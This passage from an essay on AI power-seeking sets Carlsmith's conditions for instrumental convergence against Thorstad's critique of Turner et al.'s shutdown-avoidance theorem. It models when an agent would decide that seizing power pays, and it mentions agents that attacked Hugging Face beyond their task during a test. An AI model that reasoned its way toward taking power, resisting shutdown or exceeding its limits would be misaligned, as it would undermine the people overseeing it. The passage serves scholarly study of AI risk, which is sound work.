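In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith wrote that he had been too vague about instrumental convergence in some of his earlier work, and he set out more detailed conditions. The last column of the table goes beyond his essay.

| What the agent needs | What this means | What text can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to plan | It can find, compare and carry out plans | Many written examples |
| Behaviour driven by plans | A plan determines what it does in this case | Little by itself |
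| Coherence | It keeps to the plan instead of dropping it for other priorities | Little by itself |
| Consideration of power | Its search includes plans for seeking power | The knowledge, but not the decision to search |
| Concern for outcomes | It cares at least a little about causing some result | Possibly, through imitation of people with goals |
| A long enough horizon | It cares about results far enough ahead to gain power and use it | Unclear |
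| Sufficient incentive | Seeking power looks better than its best alternative | Estimates of risks and chances |

An agent can meet some of these conditions and not others. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may know that stolen computing power would help, but have no time to steal it. Training could also produce an agent that never considers plans for gaining power, even though it knows how they would work. Carlsmith called this a "delicate dance" in 2021, because the agent would have to keep overlooking something useful that it could recognise.

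The last condition depends on everything the agent cares about. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, but she would have to lie, steal and live on the run. She also likes her job and doesn't want to go to prison. Carlsmith gives no formula, but in a simple version she steals the money if

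$$p\,(A-I)-(1-p)\,F>S$$

where $p$ is her estimated chance of success, $A$ is how much she values the proceeds, $I$ is how much she dislikes what she would have to do, $F$ is how bad failure would be, and $S$ is how satisfied she would be with her best alternative.

Strategic knowledge affects an agent's estimate of $p$, and mistakes in that estimate can make the agent more dangerous. Suppose $A=10$, $I=3$, $F=6$ and $S=1$. An agent that expects to succeed 58 per cent of the time, the figure in the misleading records of board appeals, gets 1.54 on the left-hand side and goes ahead. With the true figure of 24 per cent, it would get −2.88 and leave the company alone. But an agent with better knowledge could equally well find a plan that is likely to work.

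### Does power-seeking follow?

An agent may know that power would be useful and still not pursue it. Thorstad separates three claims that writers on instrumental convergence often conflate. The first is that power would help agents achieve many different goals. The second is that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue it. The third is much stronger, and arguments for catastrophe need it: that these agents would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

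Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned, but it would have no reason to take over the world. To conclude that misalignment would lead to catastrophe, one has to argue that the AI would care far too little about people, or so much about something else that disempowering them seemed worth it.

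Some researchers have tried to prove that most agents would seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a theorem by Turner and colleagues from 2021, which defines the power of a state $s$ as

$$\text{Power}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V_R^*(s)-R(s)\right]$$

$V_R^*(s)$ is the highest discounted reward an agent with reward function $R$ can get from $s$ onwards. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the current state, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ averages over the reward functions the agent might have. The factor in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The theorem is that if we reassign the rewards among the states in every possible way, a state with more options has more power than one with fewer options at least as often as it has less.

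In a simple case, an agent can either shut down or enter a room and settle in one of nine other final states. Only the final state earns a reward, and all ten rewards are different. Shutdown gets the highest reward in one tenth of the possible assignments. Turner and colleagues infer that agents tend to avoid shutdown, and conjecture that agents will also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

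Thorstad replies that shutdown could lead to a closed network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent might count sheep. With 91 such states and nine in the room, Dreamland contains the best state in 91 cases out of 100. If counting states predicts what agents do, developers can make them harmless by offering them Dreamland. But if agents would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, counting states doesn't predict their behaviour, and so it doesn't show that they will resist shutdown.

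He also objects that training doesn't assign values at random. A person who helps an old woman across the street didn't avoid values that favour robbing her by luck. The theorem doesn't model how agents learn their values, so we can't use it to estimate how likely a pretrained agent is to end up with dangerous ones. Thorstad also cites Gallow's argument that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer others to interact with.

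Thorstad is right that an argument for catastrophe needs more than the usefulness of power, and Carlsmith partly accepts this in his later conditions. But people also seek power when getting it takes little effort. Carlsmith says it makes little sense for most people to devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that they were going beyond their task, which is evidence that knowing the limits isn't enough to make an agent respect them. But they were trying to pass a test, and their conduct doesn't establish that they would have tried to disempower humanity.

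Carlsmith and Thorstad differ most clearly over an AI that could take over the world easily and in many different ways. Carlsmith argues that such an AI could ignore the risk of failure and choose a method it didn't mind using, so even a slight preference for the result over its best alternative would be enough to motivate a takeover. Thorstad uses the bank example to argue that an agent could be certain of success and still not want the result because of its effects on other people.
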